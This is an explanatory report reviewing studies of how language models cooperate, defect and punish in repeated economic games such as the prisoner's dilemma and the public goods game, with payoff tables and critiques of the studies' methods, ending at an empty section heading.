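# How punishment, exclusion, temptation and known endings change cooperation between language models

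## What are the games, and what does each stress change?

Researchers test whether language models cooperate by having them play repeated games from experimental economics. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to text with text; GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of such models. In the games covered here, each player earns more by cheating, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all cheat. Economists have run these games with people for decades. Researchers now run them with models too, partly because companies have begun to let models negotiate, buy and settle disputes for customers, so the same two models may deal with each other many times. Experimenters can also put cooperation under stress by letting players punish one another or expel a member, by increasing the gain from cheating, or by announcing which round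 is the last.

A round of play is a short exchange of text. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers. In one example from the paper, the model first receives the rules. It plays ten rounds with one other player, and in each round both choose option J or option F. If both choose J, they earn 3 points each, and if both choose F, they earn 1 each. If the choices differ, the player who chose J gets 0 and the player who chose F gets 5. The model then receives the history of the game so far. Both players chose J in rounds 1 to 4, and in rounds 5 and 6 the model stayed with J while the other player switched to F. The text ends with a question about which option the model chooses in round 7.

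Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, answered J because cooperation benefits both players in the long run. Gemini 3 Pro, from Google, also answered J, citing trust and reputation. GPT-5 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, answered F, citing the opponent's repeated defections and calling defection the dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. These replies are illustrations, and the one from Opus 4.6 is not typical of it. Across all the cooperation games that Affonso ran, it cooperated in only 4.5 per cent of the rounds that followed an opponent's defection. The models' choices are better evidence than their stated reasons. Although GPT-5 Nano blamed the opponent's defections, in the same games it cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of the rounds that followed an opponent's cooperation.

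Prompts that give the rules, then the history, then a question go back to Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), whose *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* was an early study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They turned a table of payoffs into plain sentences, sent the text to both players, and added both answers to the history before the next round. That text is the model's only record of earlier rounds. They labelled the options F and J so that loaded words would not influence the answers.

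Later experimenters kept the sequence and varied the details. Affonso draws a fresh pair of letters for each game and shuffles the order of the two options. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the colours blue and yellow over 100 rounds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) use the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the prompt but omit the name of the game. Their prompt includes only the ten most recent rounds, so by round 14 it no longer shows a betrayal from round 3.

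### The prisoner's dilemma

The game in the example is the prisoner's dilemma, where J means cooperate and F means defect. Its four payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
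| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points (T) instead of 3 (R). If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 (P) instead of 0 (S). A player who cares only about points in a single round therefore defects, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) adds the usual second condition for repeated play, T + S < 2R. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

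Most of the experiments with these letters use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the journal version of the study by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gives them as 10, 8, 5 and 0. The order is the same, and defecting on a cooperator still earns 2 points more than cooperating. But cooperating with a defector earns 5 points less than defecting too, rather than 1 point less as in the usual version. Cooperation rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

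People do not simply defect. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which about 37 per cent of human choices in one-round prisoner's dilemmas were cooperative.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four players, including those who gave nothing, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. A player's earnings for the round are the tokens they kept plus their share of the multiplied pot.

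If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the pot holds 60 and pays each player 24. The contributors end with 24 and the free-rider with 44. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20.

A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. In a group of four, contributing loses the player tokens but benefits the group whenever the return per token is between 0.25 and 1. The lower the return, the more a player gains by free-riding. Affonso gave each player ten tokens and used returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A player loses 0.2 per contributed token at a return of 0.8, and 0.7 at a return of 0.3. Human players in such games contribute 37.7 per cent of their tokens on average, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso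 cites.

### Why repetition can support cooperation

In a repeated game, unlike a single round, the other player sees each move and can respond to it later, so a player's choices can end up helping or hurting them. Two simple strategies show how this works.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both, although it was the simplest entry. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for good. Suppose each of them meets an opponent who defects in round 3 and otherwise always cooperates (C stands for cooperate, D for defect):

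| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | 17 | 17 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 21 | 11 |

Tit-for-tat recovers in round 4 what it lost in round 3, and then cooperation resumes. Grim trigger never cooperates again, and it scores higher here only because this opponent keeps cooperating whatever happens. An opponent that reacted would soon defect too, and both would then earn 1 point a round.

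Against either strategy, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points over ten rounds. A player who always defects earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Defecting gains 2 extra points in the first round but loses 2 in every round after it. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but doesn't guarantee it, because when both players defect from the start, neither has a reason to change alone.

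If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The standard fix is generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished. Affonso's version ignores one in ten.

All this depends on players having future rounds to lose. Some experimenters state the number of rounds, while others leave it indefinite and state the chance of another round after each one. Singh and colleagues did both, with 50 announced rounds in one condition and a 5 per cent chance of stopping after every round, or 20 rounds on average, in the other. Tirapongprasert and colleagues state a 70 per cent chance of continuing, which gives 2.3 further rounds on average. That is still enough that betraying a player who uses grim trigger lowers the betrayer's expected total payoff.

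### The four changes

A punishment option adds a stage to the public goods game. After seeing everyone's contributions, players may spend tokens to reduce another player's earnings. This is called peer punishment (unrelated to the payoff P in the prisoner's dilemma). If each token spent removes three from the target, and the three contributors in the example spend 2 tokens each, the free-rider's earnings fall from 44 to 26, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. The contributors' earnings fall from 24 to 22, so each would earn more by leaving the punishment to the other two. People often punish anyway, mostly targeting low contributors, and contributions tend to rise.

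Exclusion takes away a player's future earnings from the group instead of deducting tokens. An excluded player keeps 20 tokens a round and gets nothing from the pot, whereas each member of a group where everyone contributes earns 32. The effect on the group depends on who is expelled. If the return stays at 0.4 per token, three contributors earn 24 each with or without a free-rider, so they lose nothing by expelling one. If they expel a fellow contributor, each remaining player loses 8 tokens a round. Human groups that can expel members mostly expel low contributors, and the threat tends to raise contributions.

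The higher-temptation variants raise T and keep the rules the same. With R at 3, moving T from 5 to 7 doubles the gain from a single betrayal, from 2 points to 4, and people tend to cooperate less as that gain grows. Affonso ran the game with T at 6 and at 7. At 6, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3 points, the same as they would get from mutual cooperation, and at 7 they average 3.5. Both variants break the second condition on the payoffs, so a lower cooperation rate in them need not mean a worse joint result.

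When players know which round is last, they can defect in it without fear of retaliation. Backward induction, which reasons from the last round to the first, removes the threat of retaliation from every earlier round too. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger in a ten-round game, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, 2 more than cooperating throughout. In the human studies that Affonso summarises, most people also defect in the last round when the game's length is announced, with cooperation in that round typically settling between 10 and 20 per cent.

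### Who plays against whom

Experimenters can have a model play against a copy of itself (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a short program that follows a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat.

Fixed strategies give the most control, because every model faces the same behaviour and the experimenter knows which reply would earn the most. Akata and colleagues used a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round, to test whether a model would go back to cooperating. GPT-4 never returned to cooperation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, against five programs. In one game against a program that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then switched to the most profitable reply, defection, for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat the most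 profitable reply is to cooperate, but the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. Part of the reason is that, after a run of mutual defections, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a program that always defects, and the model increasingly mistook it for one.

Self-play, in which a model plays copies of itself, is easy to run but can mislead. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma test in which models with 32 billion parameters or more (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size) always cooperated with their own copies and with one another. When paired with a model of 8 billion parameters, each of these larger models ended in mutual defection. The small model defected, the larger one defected in reply,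 and neither returned to cooperation. Reasoning step by step before choosing weakened both patterns. From the self-play games alone, the large models would have looked like unconditional cooperators. Similarly, in Affonso's cross-play games, most models cooperated with others at most about as much as they did with copies of themselves.

The mix of opponents also affects average cooperation rates. Affonso let 16 mostly cheaper models play each other, themselves and the fixed strategies, but the nine most advanced models played only the fixed strategies, with one game per pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, in 39.8 per cent. But Opus also met more cooperation. In 72 per cent of its rounds after the first, its opponent had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku. If Haiku had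 met cooperation as often as Opus did, and had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first instead of 37 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a player who cooperates also draws more cooperation from others, but it suggests that a fair part of the gap between the two models comes from whom they played.

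### What an average leaves out

The usual measure in the prisoner's dilemma is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. In the public goods game it is the contribution level, the average number or share of tokens that players put in. Both are easy to compare across models, and both can hide the very thing a stress test looks for. Take two invented players who meet the same opponent:

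| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| Player A | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Player B | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

A and B both cooperate in half of the ten rounds, and both earn 37 points to the opponent's 17. But only A responded to the stress. It plays grim trigger, so it stopped cooperating for good after one betrayal, while B alternates between cooperating and defecting and would have made the same moves against any opponent.

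Researchers therefore also report how often a model cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and how often after the other has defected. Many models with similar averages differ on these two rates. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5 per cent of the time overall and Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral, 37.5 per cent. These overall rates pool ten games, including public goods games, so they are not pure prisoner's dilemma figures. After the other player defected, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 5.6 per cent of rounds and Ministral in 24.1 per cent. Singh and colleagues also measure niceness, which is how often a player cooperates in the first round.

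Even these finer measures do not distinguish A from B. Each cooperated in four of the eight rounds that followed a cooperative move, and neither cooperated in the one round that followed the defection. They differ only in the order of their moves, so round-by-round records are more useful than any summary.

Average contributions have a similar defect, because the same average can hide different behavior. If four players each put in 10 of their 20 tokens, each earns 26. If two players put in everything and two put in nothing, the average contribution is still 10, but the contributors earn 16 each and the free-riders 36. Only the second group has free-riders to punish or expel.

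## Does a punishment option make models cooperate more?

Being able to punish others usually makes people cooperate more. The evidence for language models is thinner, and little of it shows the same effect. Some models contribute a lot however weak the punishment is. Models that could both punish and reward gave more rewards than punishments. Only one public goods experiment in this report also included games without punishment, and its contributions were slightly lower when players could punish. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, although the latest test is from June 2026.

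### What it costs to punish a free-rider

In the four-player example, a lone free-rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 it would earn by contributing. If each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, four points cancel that gain, and a fifth makes free-riding worse than contributing.

If the free-rider reforms after being punished, each contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32. A contributor who pays for all four points alone drops to 20 for one round and more than makes up the loss in the next. But the other two contributors gain as much without paying, so each of the three would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. If all three wait, the free-rider keeps the 12 tokens. Economists use the term second-order free-riding for paying into the pot but leaving others to pay for the punishment. In an announced last round, a punisher cannot recover the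 cost because there is no later round.

Punishment can also do harm. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so a group that punishes freely can end up poorer than one in which nobody contributed. Players can also punish those who contribute a lot, which removes a reason to contribute. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that the extent of this antisocial punishment varies between human societies.

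### Models that could choose a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let models choose in every round whether to play in a group with sanctions or one without. It takes its design from a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even if they had at first preferred the one without.

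Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, then decides how many of 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, members then see what the others gave, and each has 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, while each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Players keep whatever they don't spend.

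When all seven players share a group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to every player, so the temptation to free-ride is stronger than in the four-player game. A lone free-rider gains about 15 tokens, but one punishment token from each of the other six players more than cancels that gain. Each player earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

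Players saw their own last five rounds and the past moves of all the others, but the program reshuffled the others' numbers every round, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular player later. Players also couldn't talk to each other. The prompts gave the rules and the history but no goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
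|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
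| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to reason at length before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much o3-mini reasons. Most rows average five runs. The two most expensive models had only one run each (a single game with o1-preview cost about 55 dollars), so their figures could easily change if the games were run again. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human share choosing sanctions comes only from the final periods, while the models' shares cover all 15 rounds.

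The results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, are much like people's in the first two columns and almost the opposite in the third. People gave about five punishments for every three rewards, but every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o gave almost no punishments.

Rewards can support cooperation, but they take more tokens than punishment. If each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, a contributor needs about 16 reward tokens to match what a lone free-rider gains, while 6 punishment tokens aimed at the free-rider would be enough. Rewards must also continue for as long as players contribute, whereas an effective threat of punishment uses no tokens. However, a reward only moves a token from one player to another, so the group as a whole loses nothing.

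The ratio also doesn't show how much players punished, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate because only punishment destroys tokens in this game. Llama's contributions alone would have earned each player about 51 tokens a round, but players earned about 47. The 4-token gap corresponds to roughly one punishment token per player per round. At a ratio of 0.06, that implies about 17 or 18 reward tokens, nearly the whole allowance of 20. The same calculation for o3-mini at high effort gives more than two and a half punishment tokens per player per round. In that single run, players ended with 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

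Models that often chose the group with sanctions did not always contribute a lot. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini joined that group in every round but contributed only about 11 of 20 tokens, with little variation. GPT-4o mini contributed more, nearly 15 tokens, though it stayed out of that group in about two out of five rounds.

The share choosing sanctions may also overstate support for enforcement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the extra 20 tokens as an allowance for members of the sanctioning group. But a sample record in their prompts credits a player in the other group with the same 20, and the average payoffs fit that, so joining probably brought no bonus. However, an alternative version of the prompt, framed as a community project, promises the tokens only to those who join and lets them keep what they don't spend. A model that took such wording at face value had a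 good reason to join apart from enforcement.

Every game in the study offered the group with sanctions, so the results cannot show whether Llama would have contributed less without it. Two extra runs that varied the punishment come closest to a test. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens in the original game, 18.8 when a punishment token took away 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when a punishment token cost 3 instead of 1. If fear of punishment had been holding Llama's contributions up, making punishment three times weaker should have lowered them. o1-mini, which free-rode in most rounds anyway, contributed 6.1 and 3.3 tokens in these two runs, against 5.4 in the original game. Each variant was run only once, so the differences for o1-mini may be chance.

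The models' stated reasons agree with the results of the runs in which punishment changed strength. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations for each decision into 15 categories, and an explanation could fall into several. Among the models whose cooperation held up, 91.5 per cent of the explanations for a contribution appealed to fostering cooperation and 13.5 per cent to avoiding punishment or retaliation. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a choice, but together with those runs they suggest that these models contribute for reasons other than the threat of punishment.

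### The same game with and without punishment

Teo (2026) ran the direct comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 working draft mainly about how a model's size and settings affect its play. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo crossed these with five sampling temperatures (how much chance enters the choice of each word), two degrees of numerical compression, versions with and without training to follow instructions, and three descriptions of the game, giving 360 combinations.

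The rules copy the human experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Four players stay together for ten rounds of the game in the example above. Each combination has 24 groups, to match the human sample. In the punishment condition, players see each other's contributions and may then assign each of the others up to 10 points. Each point again takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, who does not learn who assigned it.

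The comparison uses the instruction-trained versions and the neutral description of the game. It gives average contributions in the final round, and the human figures are the ones that Teo takes from earlier work, including *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by Fehr and Gächter:

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
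| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Teo gives no error margins for these averages, so the two smallest changes may be due to chance. Still, there is no gain at any size, while people gain about 12 tokens.

Part of the contrast between humans and models comes from the games without punishment. Human contributions fall over ten rounds when nobody can punish, and punishment helps mostly by preventing that decline. In Teo's games without punishment, average contributions held steady or rose at every model size, so there was no decline to prevent. The models still had room to contribute more, since only the 7B model averaged above 13 of its 20 tokens in the final round.

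The models may also not have known they could be punished. Teo reproduces the prompts, and those that ask for a contribution give the rules, the past contributions and the player's own earnings but don't mention punishment. If the punishment condition used the same prompts, a model deciding how much to contribute could notice past punishment only as an unexplained drop in its earnings, and in round 1 it would have no sign of punishment. A model that hasn't read about the punishment stage can't contribute in order to avoid punishment, as a person who knows the rules can. In that case, the experiment tests whether models adjust to losses, which is a much narrower question than whether a threat of punishment makes them cooperate.

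Teo also changed the name of the sanction and left its cost and effect alone. The figures in the table come from prompts that call it a "deduction". At four of the sizes Teo tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" as well:

| Model size | No sanction | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
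| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

In 15 of the 16 cases, contributions ended below the level without a sanction, the exception being the 7B model with "fee". "Punishment", the harshest word, drew the highest contributions of the four labels at three of the four model sizes. Because the labels don't rank in the same order across sizes, Teo concludes that the fall comes from the economic cost of the sanction and not from what the word suggests. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but wording seems to matter for its size. In the 14B model, changing "punishment" to "points" lowered contributions by almost 5 tokens, more than twice the fall that the deduction stage originally produced.

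### Who the models punished

Teo measured how the punishment a player received changed with that player's contribution. A positive slope means larger contributors received more punishment, the antisocial pattern. The slope was 0.62 in the 1.5B model, 0.54 in the 7B model and 0.41 in the 14B model. It was close to zero in the 0.5B and 3B models, and −0.25 in the 32B model, which punished low contributors more, as people mostly do.

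Punishing the wrong players doesn't seem to explain the fall in contributions. The 3B model's contributions fell the most, though it didn't favor punishing either the right or the wrong players. The 32B model punished the right players and gained nothing from it.

Among people, antisocial punishment can be revenge by free-riders on the contributors who punished them. Teo looked for revenge by correlating the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it dealt out in the next. The correlations were all close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo takes this to mean that the models do not retaliate. But the prompt that asks for punishment lists only the current round's contributions, not the punishment a player has received. Unless the models got this information some other way, even a vengeful player would have produced a correlation near zero. The result doesn't show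 what a model does when it knows that someone has punished it.

The first round gives better evidence against revenge as the cause, since nobody has been punished yet. The 1.5B and 14B models already singled out large contributors in that round, with slopes of 1.41 and 1.04. Teo describes this as a reflex aimed at whoever stands out. The 7B model doesn't fit that description, because its slope was −0.54 in round 1 and the antisocial pattern appeared only later.

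Teo treats the findings on targeting as provisional, because the slope changes direction between sizes and varies considerably with the wording. The program that converted the models' replies into numbers also recorded zero punishment when it could not read a reply, so the models punished at least as much as the data show.

### Paying to punish in a game of donations

The clearest gain from punishment comes from a different game, the Donor Game, and appeared in one of the three models tested. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of a model play this game. Each copy starts with 10 units. In every round the program pairs the players, and one player in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up. The other, the recipient, receives twice that amount. The pairings are meant to keep players from meeting the same partner again,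 so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. Donors do get some information about reputation: how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three rounds back.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the players survive and six new players replace the rest. Each new player writes its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. This repeats for ten generations. Players do not know how many rounds a game has. Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all 2024 models. They measured cooperation by the average resources at the end of the game, because every donation increases the total.

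Donors in this game can already sanction a stingy partner without spending extra units, by giving less. The Claude players' strategies came to rely on this. One from the tenth generation starts by donating 62 per cent and sharply cuts its donation to a recipient who gave less than 24 per cent in the last round. In the punishment variant, donors can also spend their own units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

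With that option, average final resources rose substantially in the Claude groups, fell substantially in the Gemini groups, and rose by a small amount in absolute terms in the GPT-4o groups. Gemini punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65 per cent and Claude in 0.06 per cent. Each generation plays the game twice, so five runs contain about 7,200 encounters. If the percentages cover all of them, Claude punished about four times in total.

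Four punishments are very unlikely to have raised cooperation directly. The threat of punishment might have raised it, since the punishment prompt reminds players that others may punish them too, and an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out. Luck could also explain the gain. Even without the punishment option, cooperation grew over the generations in three of the Claude runs and failed to grow in two. The three successful runs had started with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the other two with 44 and 47 per cent. Because so much depends on the first generation, a couple of generous starts among five runs could raise the average by themselves. Vallinder and Hughes cautiously describe an apparent increase, with large variation between runs.

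Gemini's loss is easier to explain, because punishment itself destroys resources. For each unit spent on punishment, the punisher loses one unit and the target loses two. A group that punishes in one encounter out of seven therefore gets poorer even if its donations stay the same, so the fall in Gemini's final resources doesn't by itself show that its donors became less generous.

### Punishment around a shared lake

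Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, reversed the public goods game by having players draw from a common stock instead of contributing to one. The models play villagers who fish in a lake and each need a fixed amount of fish a day to survive. The remaining fish reproduce, but overfishing can empty the lake. In each round, every villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 and may fine one other villager. Each villager then proposes a policy for the community, and they vote on the proposals. The models know these rules but not the formula that links effort to catch and regrowth. A game counts as collapsed once the stock runs too low or a villager starves.

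To check the design, Gupta and colleagues first ran it with simple fixed-rule programs. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the fish stock ran down faster than when they left it on. Stronger penalties generally helped the villagers last longer if the fish grew back at a moderate rate. These results match theory and human experiments, but they don't come from language models.

In the main experiment, the language models, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, could punish each other, but many of their villages still failed. In the harsh setting, where fish grow back slowly, villages run by smaller models collapsed early. Gupta and colleagues also removed two other features from the language-model version, learning from others' results and voting on a policy. Without either, a village lasted about 16 rounds, against an average of about 21. Punishment apparently stayed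 available in those runs, which suggests that on its own it does little to prevent collapse. How much it adds is unknown, because only the rule-based programs were tested both with and without it.

It's also unclear whether punishing cost these models anything. The prompt says the villager must pay to punish, but the published settings table lists a cost of 0 and a penalty of 10. If the language-model games used those values, villagers had no cost to avoid by leaving the punishing to others, so second-order free-riding did not arise.

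### Agents with instructions to punish

In all the language-model experiments so far, the model decided whether to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, wrote the decision into the prompt instead. Eight agents, all running Llama 3 70B, go out to eat in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counts as cooperating, and ordering the expensive one counts as defecting, because the others pay most of the difference. Each agent has one of four strategies:

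- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, and from then on cooperates.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, and it also punishes anyone who fails to punish.

The moralist is the textbook remedy for second-order free-riding. If players are punished for not punishing, they no longer save money by leaving the punishment to others.

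After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if their scores are equal and about 95 per cent if the other agent is 3 points ahead. The six simulations each run for ten meals and combine two starting mixes of strategies with three settings for how much an agent gives up to punish another.

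When punishment made the target lose three or six times as much as the punisher, moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced the reluctant cooperators in both mixes. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues interpret this as consistent with Boyd and Richerson's mathematical model of punishment, and they call their results preliminary. The agents carried out their assigned strategies without error. But the prompt told the reluctant cooperators to start cooperating once punished, and the formula spread whichever strategy scored well, so the outcome depended very little on what the language model would have chosen by itself. Chance can also determine which of two equally good strategies takes over, because there were eight agents and each had even odds of switching when the scores were equal.

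In the third setting, the prompt did not say how much the punisher or the target would lose, so the model had to fill in both amounts. The reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes, by the second meal in one of them. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that the penalties the model chose were too mild to make defection unprofitable. Each mix had only one simulation with this setting, but this part of their experiment comes closest to testing how harshly a model punishes when it sets the penalty itself.

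## Will a model pay to punish unfairness towards others?

Several models from 2024 and 2025 readily pay to punish a player who has treated someone else unfairly, and some do so more often than people. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the group games, where some of the same models gave many rewards and almost no punishments.

The evidence comes from tests of third-party punishment, in which one player divides money with another and a bystander with no stake in the division may pay to reduce the divider's earnings. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran a well-known version with people. Each unit the bystander spends in that version takes three from the divider, according to *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*.

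A player who punishes a free-rider in a public goods game may want revenge or hope to earn more later. A bystander has nothing to avenge, and nothing to gain if the players never meet again. A bystander who still pays to punish is probably enforcing a norm. To rule out future gain, most of these tests use single decisions with new players each time, so they don't show whether the punishment would make anybody behave better.

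### Fining an unfair stranger

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave this test to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Two strangers have jointly earned 30 points, and one of them divides the points, either equally or in their own favour (16:14, 17:13 and so on up to 20:10). The bystander has 10 points and can pay a stated cost of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, which leaves the other stranger's share unchanged. The six splits and ten costs make 60 decisions. Each model made all 60 decisions 1,017 times, each time with one human participant's profile in its prompt, including that person's score on a questionnaire about sensitivity to injustice.

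Suppose the split is 16:14 and punishing costs 5 points. If the bystander accepts, the two strangers end with 16 and 14 points and the bystander with 10. If the bystander punishes, the strangers end with 0 and 14 and the bystander with 5, so the gap between the strangers grows from 2 points to 14. Even at 20:10, punishing leaves the gap at 10 points and only changes which stranger is ahead. A bystander who only wanted the two strangers to end up more equal would have no reason to pay.

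People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models punished much more at a 16:14 split than at 15:15, and their punishment stayed high through 20:10. Envy of the divider can't explain this increase, because the divider already has more than the bystander at 15:15. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as a nearly all-or-none rule of accepting equal splits and punishing any others.

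All four models punished more than people did. At the average split and cost, the odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished half the time, a model with 12 times those odds would punish about 92 per cent of the time.

The cost of punishing affected the models less than it affected people. o3-mini came closest to the human response, followed by DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek-V3 reacted only weakly. Unlike people, GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

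These rates depend partly on the emotion ratings in the test. Before each decision, players had to rate how pleasant or unpleasant the split made them feel, and how strongly. When Liu and colleagues removed the ratings, both people and models punished less. The ratings had raised punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people.

Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. But asking how an unequal split feels also suggests that something is wrong with it, and a model could respond to that suggestion without any emotion-like state. Their control doesn't rule this out, because a separate group of people answered arithmetic questions on the same grid. That left punishment unchanged, but arithmetic doesn't draw attention to unfairness either.

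### The same test with other models

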